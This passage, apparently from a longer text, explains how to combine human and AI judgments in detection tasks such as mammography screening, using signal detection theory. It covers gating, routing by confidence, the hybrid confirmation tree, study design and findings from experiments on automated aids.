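A gate needs a lower threshold than a label that accompanies every film, because nobody can correct the gate's misses. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best threshold for the gate in this example is about 1.15, compared with 1.45 when the radiologist reads every film. With the gate set at 1.15, the team makes about 50 errors and the radiologist reads 193 films.

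*A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) analyses gates with a fixed software threshold, which it calls "rule-out" devices. The team's ROC curve stops at the software's false-alarm rate, because the radiologist can say yes only to the films they receive. The paper also shows that shared errors have a different effect here than when two scores are added. A stronger correlation between the radiologist and the software in signal cases improves the gated team's performance, while a stronger correlation in noise cases worsens it.

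Under the gate, the team catches a collapsed lung only if both the software and the radiologist flag it. Suppose the software catches 64% of collapsed lungs and the radiologist would catch 84% without the gate. If their misses are independent, the team catches 84% of 64%, or 54%. If the radiologist misses only films that the software also misses, the team catches the full 64%. But if the same healthy films tend to mislead both, the radiologist dismisses fewer of the software's false flags.

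Tests on mammograms suggest that a lenient gate can reduce false alarms while missing few of the cancers that radiologists caught. *A deep learning algorithm for reducing false positives in screening mammography* (2022) evaluates a rule-out gate against the radiologists' original decisions. In a set of double-read mammograms, the gate lowered the first readers' false-alarm rate from 5.3% to 4.0% and their hit rate from 82.6% to 82.4%.

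*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women in the German screening programme. The software tagged 57% of examinations as normal, but radiologists still read them. Those examinations contained 45 of the 2,881 cancers that screening found, so a rule that let radiologists skip them would have missed at least 1.6% of the cancers found. The maximum share of all cancers that screening could detect under such a rule is harder to know, because the count leaves out cancers that everyone missed.

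### Two rules for two labels

A gate is one way of applying the rule "both must say yes". The other common rule is "either may say yes". Write h₁ and f₁ for the first detector's hit and false-alarm rates, and h₂ and f₂ for the second's. If their errors are independent,

both: hit rate = h₁h₂, false-alarm rate = f₁f₂

either: hit rate = h₁ + (1 − h₁)h₂, false-alarm rate = f₁ + (1 − f₁)f₂

For two detectors with a d' of 1 and cut-offs at the midpoint, the results are:

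| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct decisions, half of cases signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 69% | 31% | 69% |
| Both must say yes | 48% | 10% | 69% |
| Either may say yes | 90% | 52% | 69% |

As in the earlier comparison of these rules, neither improves accuracy here. They differ from a single detector only in what they do with disagreements. When one detector says yes and the other says no, the likelihood ratio is h(1 − h) divided by f(1 − f). At the midpoint f equals 1 − h, so this ratio is exactly 1, and a disagreement is no evidence either way. Calling all disagreements yes therefore adds as many false alarms as hits, 21 percentage points of each. (The "either" rule's rates convert to a d' of 1.25 despite the unchanged accuracy, because d' misdescribes teams that follow such rules.)

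The rules are useful when one error matters more than the other. A hospital that most wants to avoid misses can choose "either", and one that most wants to avoid unnecessary treatment can choose "both". In *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025) point out that there are 16 ways to turn two yes-or-no results into one. If the results are independent and each test is better than chance, only "both", "either" and relying on one test alone are efficient, meaning that no other way improves the hit rate or the false-alarm rate without worsening the other.

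The product formulas fail when the detectors' errors are correlated, but the hit rate under "both" still can't exceed the lower of the two detectors' hit rates, and the hit rate under "either" can't fall below the higher one. If each detector catches 69% of signals, "both" catches between 38% and 69%, and "either" catches between 69% and 100%.

Applying the rules in sequence saves work without changing the result. Under "both", the first detector acts as a gate, and the second needs to examine only the cases that the first called positive. Under "either", the second needs to examine only the cases that the first called negative. Mastrianni and colleagues call this "rule-in", where the hospital acts on every flag without asking a radiologist. The team's false-alarm rate then cannot fall below the software's, whereas with the software as a gate, the team's detection rate cannot rise above the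 software's. Correlation between the detectors also has opposite effects under the two rules.

### Reading the highest scores first

When a gate uses a label, the number of flagged films depends on the threshold, the number of patients and how many of them are ill. The radiologist may have time to read more or fewer films than that. With the score, the hospital can rank the films, and the radiologist can read from the top until time runs out.

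Suppose the software has a d' of 2, its label uses the midpoint threshold, and 100 films in 1,000 show a collapsed lung. The label flags 227 films. If the radiologist has time to read fewer, they have to choose among the flagged films at random, and if they have time for more, they add unflagged films at random.

| Films the radiologist has time for | Collapsed lungs among them, using the label | Collapsed lungs among them, using the score |
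|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 61 |
| 227 | 84 | 84 |
| 400 | 88 | 94 |

The label is as good as the score only when the number of flagged films matches the number readers have time to check. The loss is larger when time is short, because the flagged films include both those just over the threshold and those almost certain to show a collapse, and the label doesn't distinguish them. A maker could set the threshold to match a known capacity, but a hospital's workload varies from day to day.

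The same approach can ration an expensive second test. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which AI selected women for an additional scan.

Ranking moves the cut-off to wherever the budget runs out, but the gate still limits what the team can detect, because the team misses every collapsed lung below that point.

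### Two thresholds with people in the middle

A rule can also set two thresholds on the software's score and leave only the films between them to the radiologist. The hospital treats films below the lower threshold as healthy and acts directly on films above the upper one. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes a similar rule for medical tests, called "believe the extreme", in which only people with an indeterminate first result take a second test.

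In the earlier example, the software has a d' of 2, the radiologist has a d' of 1, and half of the films show a collapsed lung. When the software reported "unsure" for scores within 0.4 of the midpoint and the radiologist read every film, the pair judged 861 of 1,000 films correctly. If the hospital instead sends the radiologist only the 193 "unsure" films and lets the software decide the rest, the total is still about 860.

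The band should end where the software becomes as reliable as the radiologist, who is right 69% of the time. This happens at a distance of 0.4 from the midpoint, where the software's score has a likelihood ratio of about 2.2 and its answer therefore has a 69% chance of being right. The software is less reliable than the radiologist closer to the midpoint and more reliable further away. This rule can't be applied to a yes-or-no label, because the label doesn't show how far the score is from the midpoint.

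The software now decides the cases at both ends of the scale, which limits what the radiologist can do. In this example it calls 73% of collapsed lungs positive on its own and dismisses 8% of them, so the team's hit rate must lie between 73% and 92%. Its false-alarm rate must lie between 8% and 27%. Mastrianni and colleagues find that the ROC curve for such a combined arrangement is similarly cut off at both ends.

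*Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes a retrospective simulation of this rule for mammograms, in which radiologists read only the moderate-risk examinations. The rule reduced their workload by 62.6% and false positives by 25.1%, and its hit rate was non-inferior to theirs, meaning it was not lower by more than a preset margin.

The German programme used two thresholds. Besides the "normal" tag, the software had a "safety net" for the roughly 1.5% of examinations it scored as most suspicious. If a radiologist called one of these unsuspicious, the software showed an alert and marked the region, and the radiologist could change their assessment or keep it. Eisemann and colleagues report that radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. This resembles the "either" rule, except that the radiologist could overrule the software's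 yes.

They also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. The cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the group without AI, and recalls for further tests 15% lower. The comparison needs some caution because radiologists chose when to use the software, often after seeing its tag, and the researchers had to correct for this statistically.

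### Routing by risk in a screening trial

MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, provides stronger evidence about routing. European programmes often have two radiologists read each mammogram. In MASAI, software assessed each examination and decided whether one radiologist or two would read it. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% went to a single reader. Because at least one radiologist read every examination, the rule did not cap detection as a gate does by leaving some examinations unread.

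*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women. The hit rate was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% with standard double reading, while the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after one screening round has missed them and before the next. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show only that the AI group did not do much worse, and it succeeded. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the AI group's radiologists also had 44.2% less reading to do.

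The trial doesn't isolate the value of routing, because the software also pointed out suspicious findings to the radiologists. This may account for much of the higher hit rate. But the results show that a programme can drop the second reader from most examinations, chosen by risk, and still detect more cancers overall.

The cut-off determines how much reading such a rule saves. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* models two triage workflows for the same women. One would have reduced the reading workload by 44% and missed one cancer that routine double reading found. The other, with a different software setting, would have reduced it by 37% and missed none.

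### Routing by confidence when people check AI outputs

The same kind of rule can determine which outputs of an AI system people should check. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The task was to judge whether each sentence was factually accurate.

The AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that reached that verdict. Human raters recruited online judged the same sentences without help, and their majority verdict was the human answer. The rule used the AI's answer if the AI's confidence was above 0.62 and the human answer otherwise.

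| Who decides | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| Majority of people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding low-confidence sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's search results and quoted evidence | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall, but the rule used the confidence score to pick out 280 sentences on which they were better. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. That gave the team 30 more correct answers, which accounts for the whole gain of 1.6 percentage points. Nobody could have picked out those 280 sentences from the AI's verdicts alone. Because the rule applied the score, the people didn't have to see it for the team to benefit.

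The gain is modest and may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 0.62 cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy. However, many cut-offs below 0.74 also beat the AI alone. The larger gain came from improving people's accuracy on the sentences they received. When they saw the evidence the AI had found but not its verdict, their majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. That advantage may not last. When Jain and colleagues repeated the test with more practised raters, routing still helped, but the evidence no longer made a significant difference.

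This arrangement also limits the team's accuracy. The AI was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it rated alone, so even perfect human raters could have raised the team's accuracy to only about 93.5%. Human raters don't see the errors the AI makes confidently, and a more capable but badly calibrated AI rater would make this worse.

### Combining two confidence reports

Routing gives each case to one judge. A statistical rule can instead combine both judges' answers on every case, weighted by their confidence, which comes closer to the ideal sum of log likelihood ratios. The person reports a judgment and their confidence in it without seeing the machine's output, and a formula, instead of the person, combines the two judgments.

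Steyvers and colleagues built a model that many later studies are based on. In their experiment, 145 people sorted images into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven", and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five neural networks classified the same images and gave a probability for each category. The researchers distorted the images to different degrees to make the task harder.

The model assumes that each judge, human or machine, has a hidden strength of evidence for every category. These strengths follow bell curves and can be correlated between judges. From images with known answers, the model estimates how accurate each judge is, how their stated confidence relates to the hidden evidence, and how strongly their errors overlap. It then calculates the most probable category for each new image. The estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine and about 0.7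 between two people, so a machine usually added more new evidence than a second person.

Steyvers and colleagues also removed the confidence reports from the combination one at a time:

| What the rule receives | Accuracy, least distorted images | Accuracy, most distorted images |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels only | 90.1% | 67.4% |
| Both labels and the human's confidence | 91.1% | 70.1% |
| Both labels and the machine's confidence | 92.8% | 73.8% |
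| Both labels and both confidences | 93.3% | 74.8% |

The loss from reducing the machine's output to a label was 2.2 points on the clearest images and 4.7 on the most distorted. The loss from reducing the human's report to a label was 0.5 and 1.0. The machine reported probabilities for all 16 categories while the person gave one rating on a three-step scale, so the difference doesn't show that human confidence is inherently less informative. The losses may also differ in size for yes-or-no detection, where a label discards less than it does with 16 categories. Still, both losses grew when the evidence was weaker and close calls were more common.

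*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the model to language models. It derives the machine's confidence from *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, so the method does not depend on the language model's stated certainty.

To combine judgments statistically, the hospital needs past cases with assessments from both judges and known answers, and it has to update the model if either judge changes. Radiologists also have to rate every film before they see the score. A rule that uses only two labels avoids training a model but discards evidence from both judges.

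### The hybrid confirmation tree

The "both" and "either" rules each give a fixed answer when the human and the AI disagree. In a *hybrid confirmation tree*, a second human decides those cases without advice from the AI. The first human and the AI judge each case separately, and their answer stands if they agree. The rule uses labels by design, and at least one person always supports the final answer.

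Write p for the accuracy of each human and a for that of the AI. If all errors are independent, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give the tree's accuracy as

pa + p(1 − a)p + (1 − p)ap

The terms cover the cases where the human and the AI are both right, where only the human is right and the tiebreaker agrees, and where only the AI is right and the tiebreaker agrees. If every judge has a d' of 1 and is right 69% of the time, the tree is right 77% of the time and needs a tiebreaker in 43% of cases. One person who makes ideal use of the AI's label is right 74% of the time, and ideally combining all three judges' full evidence would give 81%.

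Berger and colleagues compared the tree with ordinary AI advice, in which a person sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision. They reanalysed 10 data sets with more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies and spotting deepfake videos. To simulate the tree, they paired people's unaided answers in every possible way and let the second person's answer break ties. The tree was more accurate in all 10 data sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled data. In some data sets, the advised people had seen the AI's confidence or probabilities, so the tree was more accurate even though it used less of the AI's output.

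Its advantage came from disagreements, which made up about a third of cases:

| When the first human and the AI disagreed | Share of all cases | Final answer right with AI advice | Final answer right with a tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

Advised people mostly kept their first answer. Tiebreakers had no first answer to defend, so they sided with a correct AI about twice as often as advised people. They also sided with a wrong AI more often, because cases that mislead the AI tend to mislead people too. But the AI was right in most disagreements, and the gains outweighed the losses. Based on these averages, the tree gains 7.8 points in the first row and loses 4.3 in the second. The net gain of 3.5 points accounts for most of the measured difference.

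Berger and colleagues say AI advice is weak because people distinguish poorly between right and wrong advice and because they take too little of it. The figures in the table mainly support the second explanation. If accepting correct advice counts as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm, advised people have a d' of about 0.43. The same calculation for tiebreakers gives about 0.48, which is hardly better, so the main change was in how often the AI's answer prevailed.

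It is unclear whether the people add anything to accuracy. By the same averages, disagreements that the tree resolved correctly made up about 21% of all cases. Accepting the AI's answer in every disagreement would also have given 21%. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, an earlier study of six data sets, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found that the AI alone was more accurate than the tree on all six.

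The formula shows that, if errors are independent, the tree does better than the AI when the AI's odds of being right are lower than the square of a human's odds. If people are right 69% of the time, their odds are 2.24 to 1, and the tree helps as long as the AI is right less than about 83% of the time. Correlated errors lower that limit. If the AI is more accurate than the limit, the remaining reasons to use the tree are that a person approves each decision, which may matter for legal accountability, for example, and that the tree loses less accuracy than AI advice does.

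The AI's threshold still matters, even though the tree uses only the AI's label. If the threshold makes the AI label every case yes, the final answer is yes when either human says yes. If it makes the AI label every case no, both humans have to say yes. Thresholds between these extremes produce a range of hit and false-alarm rates, and a hospital can choose among them without retraining its staff.

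The tree's main drawback is that it often needs a second person. Across the 10 data sets, the share of cases that needed a tiebreaker ranged from 22% for book reviews to 49% for fake hotel reviews. At those rates, a hospital would need 1,220 to 1,490 human judgments per 1,000 films, compared with 1,000 under AI advice. At the average disagreement rate of about 33%, each additional correct decision takes roughly seven more human judgments. But extra people alone do not explain the tree's performance, because in the earlier study it was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments.

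The result also depends on who breaks the ties. People in the least accurate third did 17 points better in a tree than with AI advice when the tiebreaker came from the most accurate third, but about one point worse when the tiebreaker came from their own group. A hospital could therefore have junior staff read every film and reserve senior radiologists for disagreements, though senior radiologists' time is expensive.

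*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* calculated the effect of replacing one reader with AI in a programme that already pays for two, and leaving disputed cases to human arbitration. Ordinary readings fell by 46.4%, from 249,916 to 133,943, while arbitration readings rose by 60.3%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Total reading time still fell by 32.1%, which implies that one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings. A hospital with only one reader per film has no second reading to give up, so every arbitration is additional work.

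## How combined sensitivity is measured

The upper limits calculated so far assume ideal users. To measure how much sensitivity real radiologists lose when they see a label instead of a score, a researcher needs four conditions on comparable films: the radiologist alone, the software alone, the radiologist with the label, and the radiologist with the score. The software's scores give its full ROC curve and the point on it at the hospital's threshold.

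| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Radiologist with label, radiologist alone | Does the label help? |
| Radiologist with label, software at its deployed threshold | Does the radiologist improve on the label? |
| Radiologist with score, software's whole ROC curve | Does the radiologist improve on the score? |
| Radiologist with score, radiologist with label | What does hiding the score cost these people? |

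Studies often leave out the condition in which readers see the detector's scores. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which advises makers of detection software for radiology, recommends comparing readers who have the software with readers who don't. This comparison can show whether the software helps, but not whether it would help more if it displayed its scores.

The software-alone condition matters because people can improve with an aid and still do worse than the aid, which a comparison with unaided people cannot show. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues) reanalysed five experiments in which people using a face recognition system consistently performed worse than the system alone.

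Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared operators using two-level and four-level alarms with the machine alone, but tested nobody without an alarm. Zhou concludes that operators added less as the machine's ability approached their own, although the study never measured their unaided ability. Neither the label ceiling nor the score ceiling can be calculated without that measurement. Zhou also excluded a participant whose accuracy fell below the machine's, which biases the comparison in the operators' favour.

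### Why one d' can mislead

A radiologist who sees the detector's yes-or-no label uses two criteria, one for each label. The pair's ROC curve therefore differs from that of a single Gaussian detector, and the pair's d' can change even when the sensitivity of the radiologist and the detector stays the same.

Suppose the software has a d' of 2 and a midpoint threshold, the radiologist has a d' of 1, and misses and false alarms are equally bad. When half of the films show a collapsed lung, ideal use of the label gives a combined d' of 2.06. When one film in ten does, the radiologist's ideal criteria are stricter, and the pair has a hit rate of 41% and a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, which convert to a d' of 1.75.

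The pair's d' is lower than the software's own d' of 2, even though the pair makes fewer errors. In 1,000 films, the pair makes about 81 errors, compared with 159 for someone who follows every label and 99 for the radiologist alone. The pair's d' is low because the radiologist now says yes to almost no unflagged films, so the pair misses nearly every collapsed lung that the software missed.

A single d' can also overstate how well a team performs. Under the "either" rule, a radiologist and software that each have a d' of 1 and a midpoint cut-off reach a team d' of 1.25, but accuracy stays at 69%. A Gaussian detector with a d' of 1.25 could reach 73% by centring its cut-off. With the software's threshold fixed, the team can reach at most about 72% under this rule if the radiologist becomes stricter. The difference is small here, but the d' of 1.25 is a prediction about cut-offs the team has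 not used, and it is based on a curve that does not describe the team.

### Area under the curve and expected cost

Researchers can avoid relying on one operating point by asking radiologists to rate their confidence and measuring the area under the resulting ROC curve. The FDA suggests that readers first give the yes or no they would give in practice and then a rating consistent with it. Software with a d' of 2 and a radiologist with a d' of 1, the pair whose d' fell from 2.06 to 1.75, have an area of 0.91 with ideal use of the label, whether collapsed lungs are common or rare.

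The area under the curve includes cut-offs that no hospital would use, so a team can have a larger area than another and still do worse at the cut-off it uses. It also requires ratings that readers may not use in their normal work. In *Docs are ROCs*, Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020) object to 100-point scales for lung nodules, which radiologists in practice report only as present or absent. If the software acts as a gate, the team can't reach some false-alarm rates, so Mastrianni and colleagues use the *partial area*, which covers only the rates the team can reach. Partial areas are comparable only over the same range.

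The expected loss per film, defined earlier for choosing thresholds, measures the decisions themselves. Figures from Mastrianni and colleagues show how it can differ from d'. On a set of mammograms, radiologists had a hit rate of 76.3% and a false-alarm rate of 23.2%. The researchers calculated that if an AI gate had removed some of the images, letting through 30% of the healthy ones, the hit rate would have fallen to 62.2% and the false-alarm rate to 6.6%.

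These rates imply that d' rose from 1.45 to 1.82, which looks like a clear improvement. But suppose the same rates held for 10,000 women, 50 of whom had cancer. The gate would miss 7 more cancers and avoid about 1,650 false alarms. It would be the better choice only if missing a cancer were less than about 230 times as bad as a false alarm. (The calculation assumes that radiologists would keep their old criterion behind the gate, which Mastrianni and colleagues consider unlikely.)

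Calculating expected cost requires a prevalence and a cost ratio, and people may disagree about both. Expected cost also depends on both the team's sensitivity and its choice of criterion, so a team with excellent evidence can have a high expected cost because its criterion is in the wrong place. Publishing the hit and false-alarm rates at least lets each hospital recalculate expected cost with its own prevalence and cost ratio.

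### Efficiency and the two shortfalls

*Efficiency* is observed combined performance relative to the best possible with the same information. In terms of d', it is the observed value divided by the ceiling. For people who saw only a label, the distance from the score ceiling has two parts:

score ceiling − observed d' = (score ceiling − label ceiling) + (label ceiling − observed d')

The first bracket is the loss from binarising, which would occur even with an ideal user. The second is the loss from imperfect use. In the experiment where Bartlett and McCarley showed people only labels, scores averaged 0.98 below the ceiling, with 0.33 due to binarising and 0.65 due to imperfect use.

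The cost of binarising is what an ideal user would gain from seeing the score, and real users may gain less. Suppose a radiologist and software with a d' of 2 each, in the balanced case, produce these results (the observed values are invented):

| What the radiologist sees | Ceiling | Observed d' | Efficiency | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 2.60 | 2.20 | 85% | 33% |
| Score | 2.83 | 2.30 | 81% | 36% |

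Binarising lowers the ceiling by 0.23, but hiding the score lowers this radiologist's performance by only 0.10. With the score, performance is better but efficiency is lower, because the ceiling is higher. An efficiency of 85% is also less impressive than it seems, because a radiologist who ignored the label would have an efficiency of 77%. The last column avoids this problem by measuring how far the pair got from 2.00, which either achieves alone, towards the ceiling.

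The ceilings are estimates. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* derives the label ceiling from the user's unaided d', so an error in that measurement carries over into the efficiency. If the person and the machine share errors, the ceiling is too high and the user seems less efficient than they are. Because the label ceiling varies with the operating point, it has to match the signal prevalence and the penalties for errors that participants faced. In the earlier example, a user who reached 1.75 with rare signals would be fully efficient, but would seem to fall short if judged against 2.06.

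### Unfair comparisons

When people see only a machine's label, a fair baseline is the machine's performance at its deployed threshold. A common mistake is to use the machine's whole ROC curve instead. In the earlier example, the software has a d' of 2 and the radiologist has a d' of 1. The area under the software's whole curve is 0.92, but at its deployed threshold the area is 0.84. A radiologist who uses the label perfectly reaches 0.91. Comparing that with 0.92 would suggest that the radiologist worsens the software's performance, when the threshold causes the loss. With the score, the same radiologist could reach 0.94.

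Deza, Surana and Eckstein (2019), in *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search*, plotted people this way. Participants searched computer-generated scenes for people holding weapons, with coloured boxes marking the software's detections. Participants saw no confidence scores and no boxes for detections with a confidence below 0.8, but the plots show the software's performance at every threshold. The unfairness did not decide the result in this case, because the software had a d' of 2.78 even at the 0.8 threshold, while the less sensitive participants had 2.62 with the boxes.

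The whole curve is still the right comparison for deciding whether to replace the pair with the software, since a hospital using the software alone could choose the threshold. But it isn't suitable for judging how well people used a label.

Averaging radiologists' hit and false-alarm rates can also make their comparison with software unfair. Suppose two radiologists both have a d' of 2, but one is lenient (98% hits, 50% false alarms) and the other is strict (50% hits, 2% false alarms). Their average rates are 74% and 26%, which give a d' of about 1.3, so the average is well below the curve that both radiologists are on. The software's curve isn't lowered in this way, so the comparison favours the software. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer cite a review in which at least 70% of publications comparing people with AI used such averages.

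Their remedy is a *summary ROC curve*, a method from the meta-analysis of medical tests that fits one curve through all the readers' points. They applied it to a well-known study of skin cancer, in which the average result of 22 dermatologists fell below the software's curve. The dermatologists' summary curve had an area of 0.97, compared with 0.94 for the software. The reanalysis used dermatologists' results read off a published graph, and a curve fitted across people who differ in skill may not match any individual's curve. Still, the reanalysis removes the software's apparent advantage.

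### Extreme rates, readers and rare signals

A hit rate of 1 or a false-alarm rate of 0 makes d' infinite. Bartlett and McCarley avoided this by adding 0.5 to each of the four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections). With 50 signal and 50 noise cases, a perfect record then gives a d' of about 4.7, and this maximum depends on the number of cases. Perfect hit or false-alarm rates are common with good aids. A team with a true d' of 3.6 and a midpoint cut-off would catch all 50 signals in about one in six tests.

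Results also depend on which readers and cases are in the test. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer reanalysed a study that found software significantly better than four radiologists at detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. The software's area of 0.77 fell within the 95% confidence interval for the radiologists' summary area of 0.73. That interval, which allowed for differences between readers, ran from 0.66 to 0.83. The FDA recommends confidence intervals that reflect variation in both readers and cases. It notes that having every reader judge every case gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases.

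If the same people read with and without the software, improvement from practice can be mistaken for a benefit of the software. Deza and colleagues guarded against this by giving 120 people two sessions each, with the software in both, neither, only the first or only the second. Averaged over all sessions, d' was 0.2 to 0.3 higher with the software. But in the second session, people who had just received the software did not have a significantly higher d' than people who had never had it.

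For software that readers consult while looking at the image, the FDA describes a cross-over design, in which readers first review half of the cases with the software and half without it, then swap the halves in a second session. It recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that readers forget the cases. Showing the software's output straight after an unaided reading is quicker, but it gives readers extra time on each case. They may also hold back on their first answer because they know help is coming, which exaggerates the software's benefit.

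The precision of a hit rate depends on the number of signal cases, not the number of noise cases. With 50 of each and a midpoint cut-off, a d' of 2.6 has a standard error of about 0.35, which is larger than the 0.23 difference between the label and score ceilings in the balanced example. If only 10 of the 100 cases were signals, the standard error would be about 0.58.

In the running example, where one film in ten shows a collapsed lung, an ideal radiologist catches 67% of the collapses with the label and 74% with the score. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial with separate films for each format would need about 660 collapsed lungs per group, or 6,600 films. If only one film in a hundred showed a collapse, detecting the same difference would take about 66,000 films per group. Showing the same films in both formats reduces the number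 of films needed, because differences in difficulty between films largely cancel out.

Most laboratory studies therefore add extra signal cases, which the FDA permits when very low prevalence makes a field trial impractical. But readers may change how they read if they notice how common the disease is in the test. For a radiologist with a label, this change moves both criteria, which alters the pair's hit rate, false-alarm rate and d'. Putting the true prevalence into the cost formula afterwards corrects the weights on the two kinds of error, but it cannot recover the hit and false-alarm rates those readers would have had in ordinary work.

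## What people achieve with a label

Bartlett and McCarley tested people on a task for which both ceilings are easy to calculate. Participants saw square pictures of 256 by 256 blue and orange dots and had to say which colour dominated. Each dot had a 52% chance of being one colour and a 48% chance of being the other. The researchers asked participants to imagine they were geologists sorting a fictional mineral, Vibranium, into a blue and an orange strain.

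An automated aid showed its answer for one second before each picture appeared. The aid based each answer on a random number drawn from one of two bell curves, depending on the true strain. The curves were three standard deviations apart, giving the aid a d' of 3, and its threshold was midway between them, so it was right 93% of the time. Its errors were independent of the participants' errors by design. Participants were told the aid's accuracy and that they could disagree with it. After practising, each person judged 100 pictures alone and 100 with the aid, and learned after every picture whether they had been right.

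The researchers ran three experiments, with 40, 37 and 36 participants. In the first and third, the aid showed its colour and a number for the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". Participants in these experiments were told that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right. In the second, the aid showed only the colour. In the third, participants also gained five points for each correct answer and lost five for each error.

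| Experiment | What the aid showed | Gain in d' over working alone | Distance below the score ceiling | Distance below the label ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Colour and number | 0.48 | 1.06 | 0.75 |
| 2 | Colour | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| 3 | Colour and number, with points | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.66 |

The aid helped in all three experiments. Participants' accuracy, calculated from the reported hit and false-alarm rates, was about 84% without the aid and 90% with it. But they would have reached 93% by copying the aid's colour every time.

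The two ceilings are about 0.3 apart, and people performed 0.65 to 0.75 below the lower one. In the first and third experiments, the score was on the screen, so the whole shortfall of about 1.0 from the higher ceiling came from people using the score poorly.

### Seven benchmarks

Bartlett and McCarley compared these results with the predictions of seven methods for combining a person's judgment with the aid's. The table gives each method's predicted d' minus the observed d', pooled over the three experiments.

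| How the pair reaches its answer | Predicted minus observed d' |
|---|---|
| Add the two strengths of evidence, weighted by d' | +1.00 |
| Add them with equal weights | +0.92 |
| Use the best two criteria, one for each label | +0.69 |
| Say orange if either says orange | +0.46 |
| Let the more sensitive one decide alone | +0.29 |
| In a disagreement, follow the aid 93% of the time | +0.11 |
| In a disagreement, toss a coin | −0.27 |

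The closest match is a strategy called *probability matching*, in which people settle disagreements at random but favour the aid as often as it is usually right. People do something similar in guessing games, where they spread their bets in proportion to the odds when they should always back the favourite. (As before, d' flatters the "either" rule. For someone with an unaided d' of 2.2, roughly the average here, it would give about 90% correct answers, no more than the participants achieved.)

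Participants did not actually match probabilities. Doing so would have meant giving way to the aid in 93% of disagreements, and so almost always agreeing with it, but they overruled it far more often. Bartlett and McCarley recommend the model only for rough forecasts. A designer who knows the d' of the unaided operator and of the aid can use it to estimate what the two will achieve together.

*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) found that, by the same standard, teams of a person and an aid whose d' was 3 were substantially less efficient than pairs of people working together.

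### The number that people ignored

Showing the number brought no credible gain. The aid raised d' by 0.07 less when it showed the number (experiment 1) than when it showed only the colour label (experiment 2), with a 95% interval from 0.41 in favour of the label to 0.27 in favour of the number. An ideal user would have gained about 0.3 from the number. A benefit that large is unlikely, but the comparison does not rule out one half that size.

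Bartlett and McCarley point out that people could have used the number well even without the ideal weights needed to reach the score ceiling. Equal weights would have lowered d' by only 0.08. People could also have used a simple rule of thumb, following the aid when its number was high and their own eyes when it was low.

A person with a d' of 2.2 does best by switching at a number of about 0.6, and the rule then gives 96.0% correct answers. That is more than the 95.4% an ideal user could reach with the label alone, but less than the score ceiling of 96.9%. The rule needs no arithmetic, and participants could have learned it from the feedback they got on every trial. Bartlett and McCarley suspect that people disregarded the number to save the effort of reading and remembering it.

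Bartlett and McCarley then tried to make the number easier to understand. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (2019), they repeated the task with the strength of evidence shown as a raw value, a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating, and in a third experiment as words, with or without a spatial display. Performance was similar in every format and still matched the predictions of some of the least efficient models. In theory, the likelihood ratio should have helped most, because it already accounts for how much weight the aid should get.

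### Sluggish criteria

Participants shifted their criteria towards the aid's answer, but only about half as far as they should have. When Bartlett and McCarley fitted the contingent criterion model to all three experiments, the two criteria were at −0.54 and 0.60, measured from the midpoint, while the best positions were −1.19 and 1.19. In effect, participants treated an aid that was right 93% of the time as if it were right about 78% of the time.

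Psychologists call such insufficient adjustments *sluggish*. People working without an aid also adjust too little when signals become rarer or one kind of error has worse consequences. Researchers have found this in laboratory tasks, factory inspection and the reading of dental X-rays.

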